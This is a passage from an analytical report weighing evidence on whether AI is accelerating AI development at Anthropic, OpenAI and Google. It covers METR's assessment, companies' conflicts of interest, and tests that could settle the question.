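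Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12. People overestimate how much AI helps them, but the two companies also asked different questions, and Anthropic may be ahead. Naam discusses that last possibility, and METR's results are consistent with it, since the speedup was 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for the whole industry. OpenAI's base models improved unusually fast in 2026, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had finally fixed its pretraining and applied two years of research at once.

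If Anthropic is ahead because of its AI, its rivals should speed up too when they have equally good agents, but they won't necessarily do so if its lead comes from its staff or a particular training method. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Who gains from looking fast

METR published its assessment on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Salvaggio points out that the company had commissioned the assessment, was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and had removed the evidence that METR found most useful. Investors will pay more for a company whose product helps build the next one. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from the headline finding, and readers couldn't check the evidence behind it.

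METR took no payment and made its own judgement. The conflict of interest is more worrying where Anthropic controlled what METR saw. A company that wanted to make its progress look fast could share only the encouraging data, without anyone saying anything false.

Anthropic's other statements don't look much like an attempt to exaggerate. In June it wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". In August it said more firmly in its public report than in its private one that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. A company in its position also has reasons to look slow, because fast self-improvement alarms regulators and could trigger its own safety commitments.

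Google has the same mixed motives. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, the laboratory's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's enormous spending. The remarks by Brin and Kavukcuoglu fit Google's interest in that thesis, while the finding of no acceleration goes against it, which makes the finding more credible. However, the finding appeared in a safety report, where a company would rather not announce that its AI is speeding out of control.

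The conflict of interest is a reason to give less weight to what a company says about itself, but it is not proof that the pace hasn't changed. Naam proposes that every company publish more data, which would help whichever side is right.

### What would count against each view

Some of the most quoted figures don't show whether AI development is speeding itself up. AI-written code, hours of agent work and the number of new models can all rise while progress stays steady, as AI-written code did at Google.

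Naam's case would be much weaker if Google's index began to rise faster while its compute and staff grew at their usual rates. It would also be weaker if Anthropic released the redacted passages and they showed, for example, a controlled comparison in which teams with better agents improved their models much faster. Evidence that AI had begun to choose successful research directions by itself would remove one of the sceptics' main reasons for expecting the loop to stay weak.

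People who think AI is already driving a large speedup would have to reconsider if Anthropic's gains fell back to about 15 index points a year while its staff used AI more than ever. They would also have to reconsider if OpenAI and Google acquired agents as good as the ones Anthropic had in October 2026, used them as heavily, and still improved no faster. In either case, a new training method or some other one-time gain would be the likelier explanation for Anthropic's good year.

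OpenAI could provide a clear test by repeating its study in October 2027 with a fixed set of tasks. If the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time starts doubling every 3.6 months, as time horizons do on METR's tasks, it will rise from about 16 minutes to more than two and a half hours. If it keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October 2026, it will still be under half an hour.
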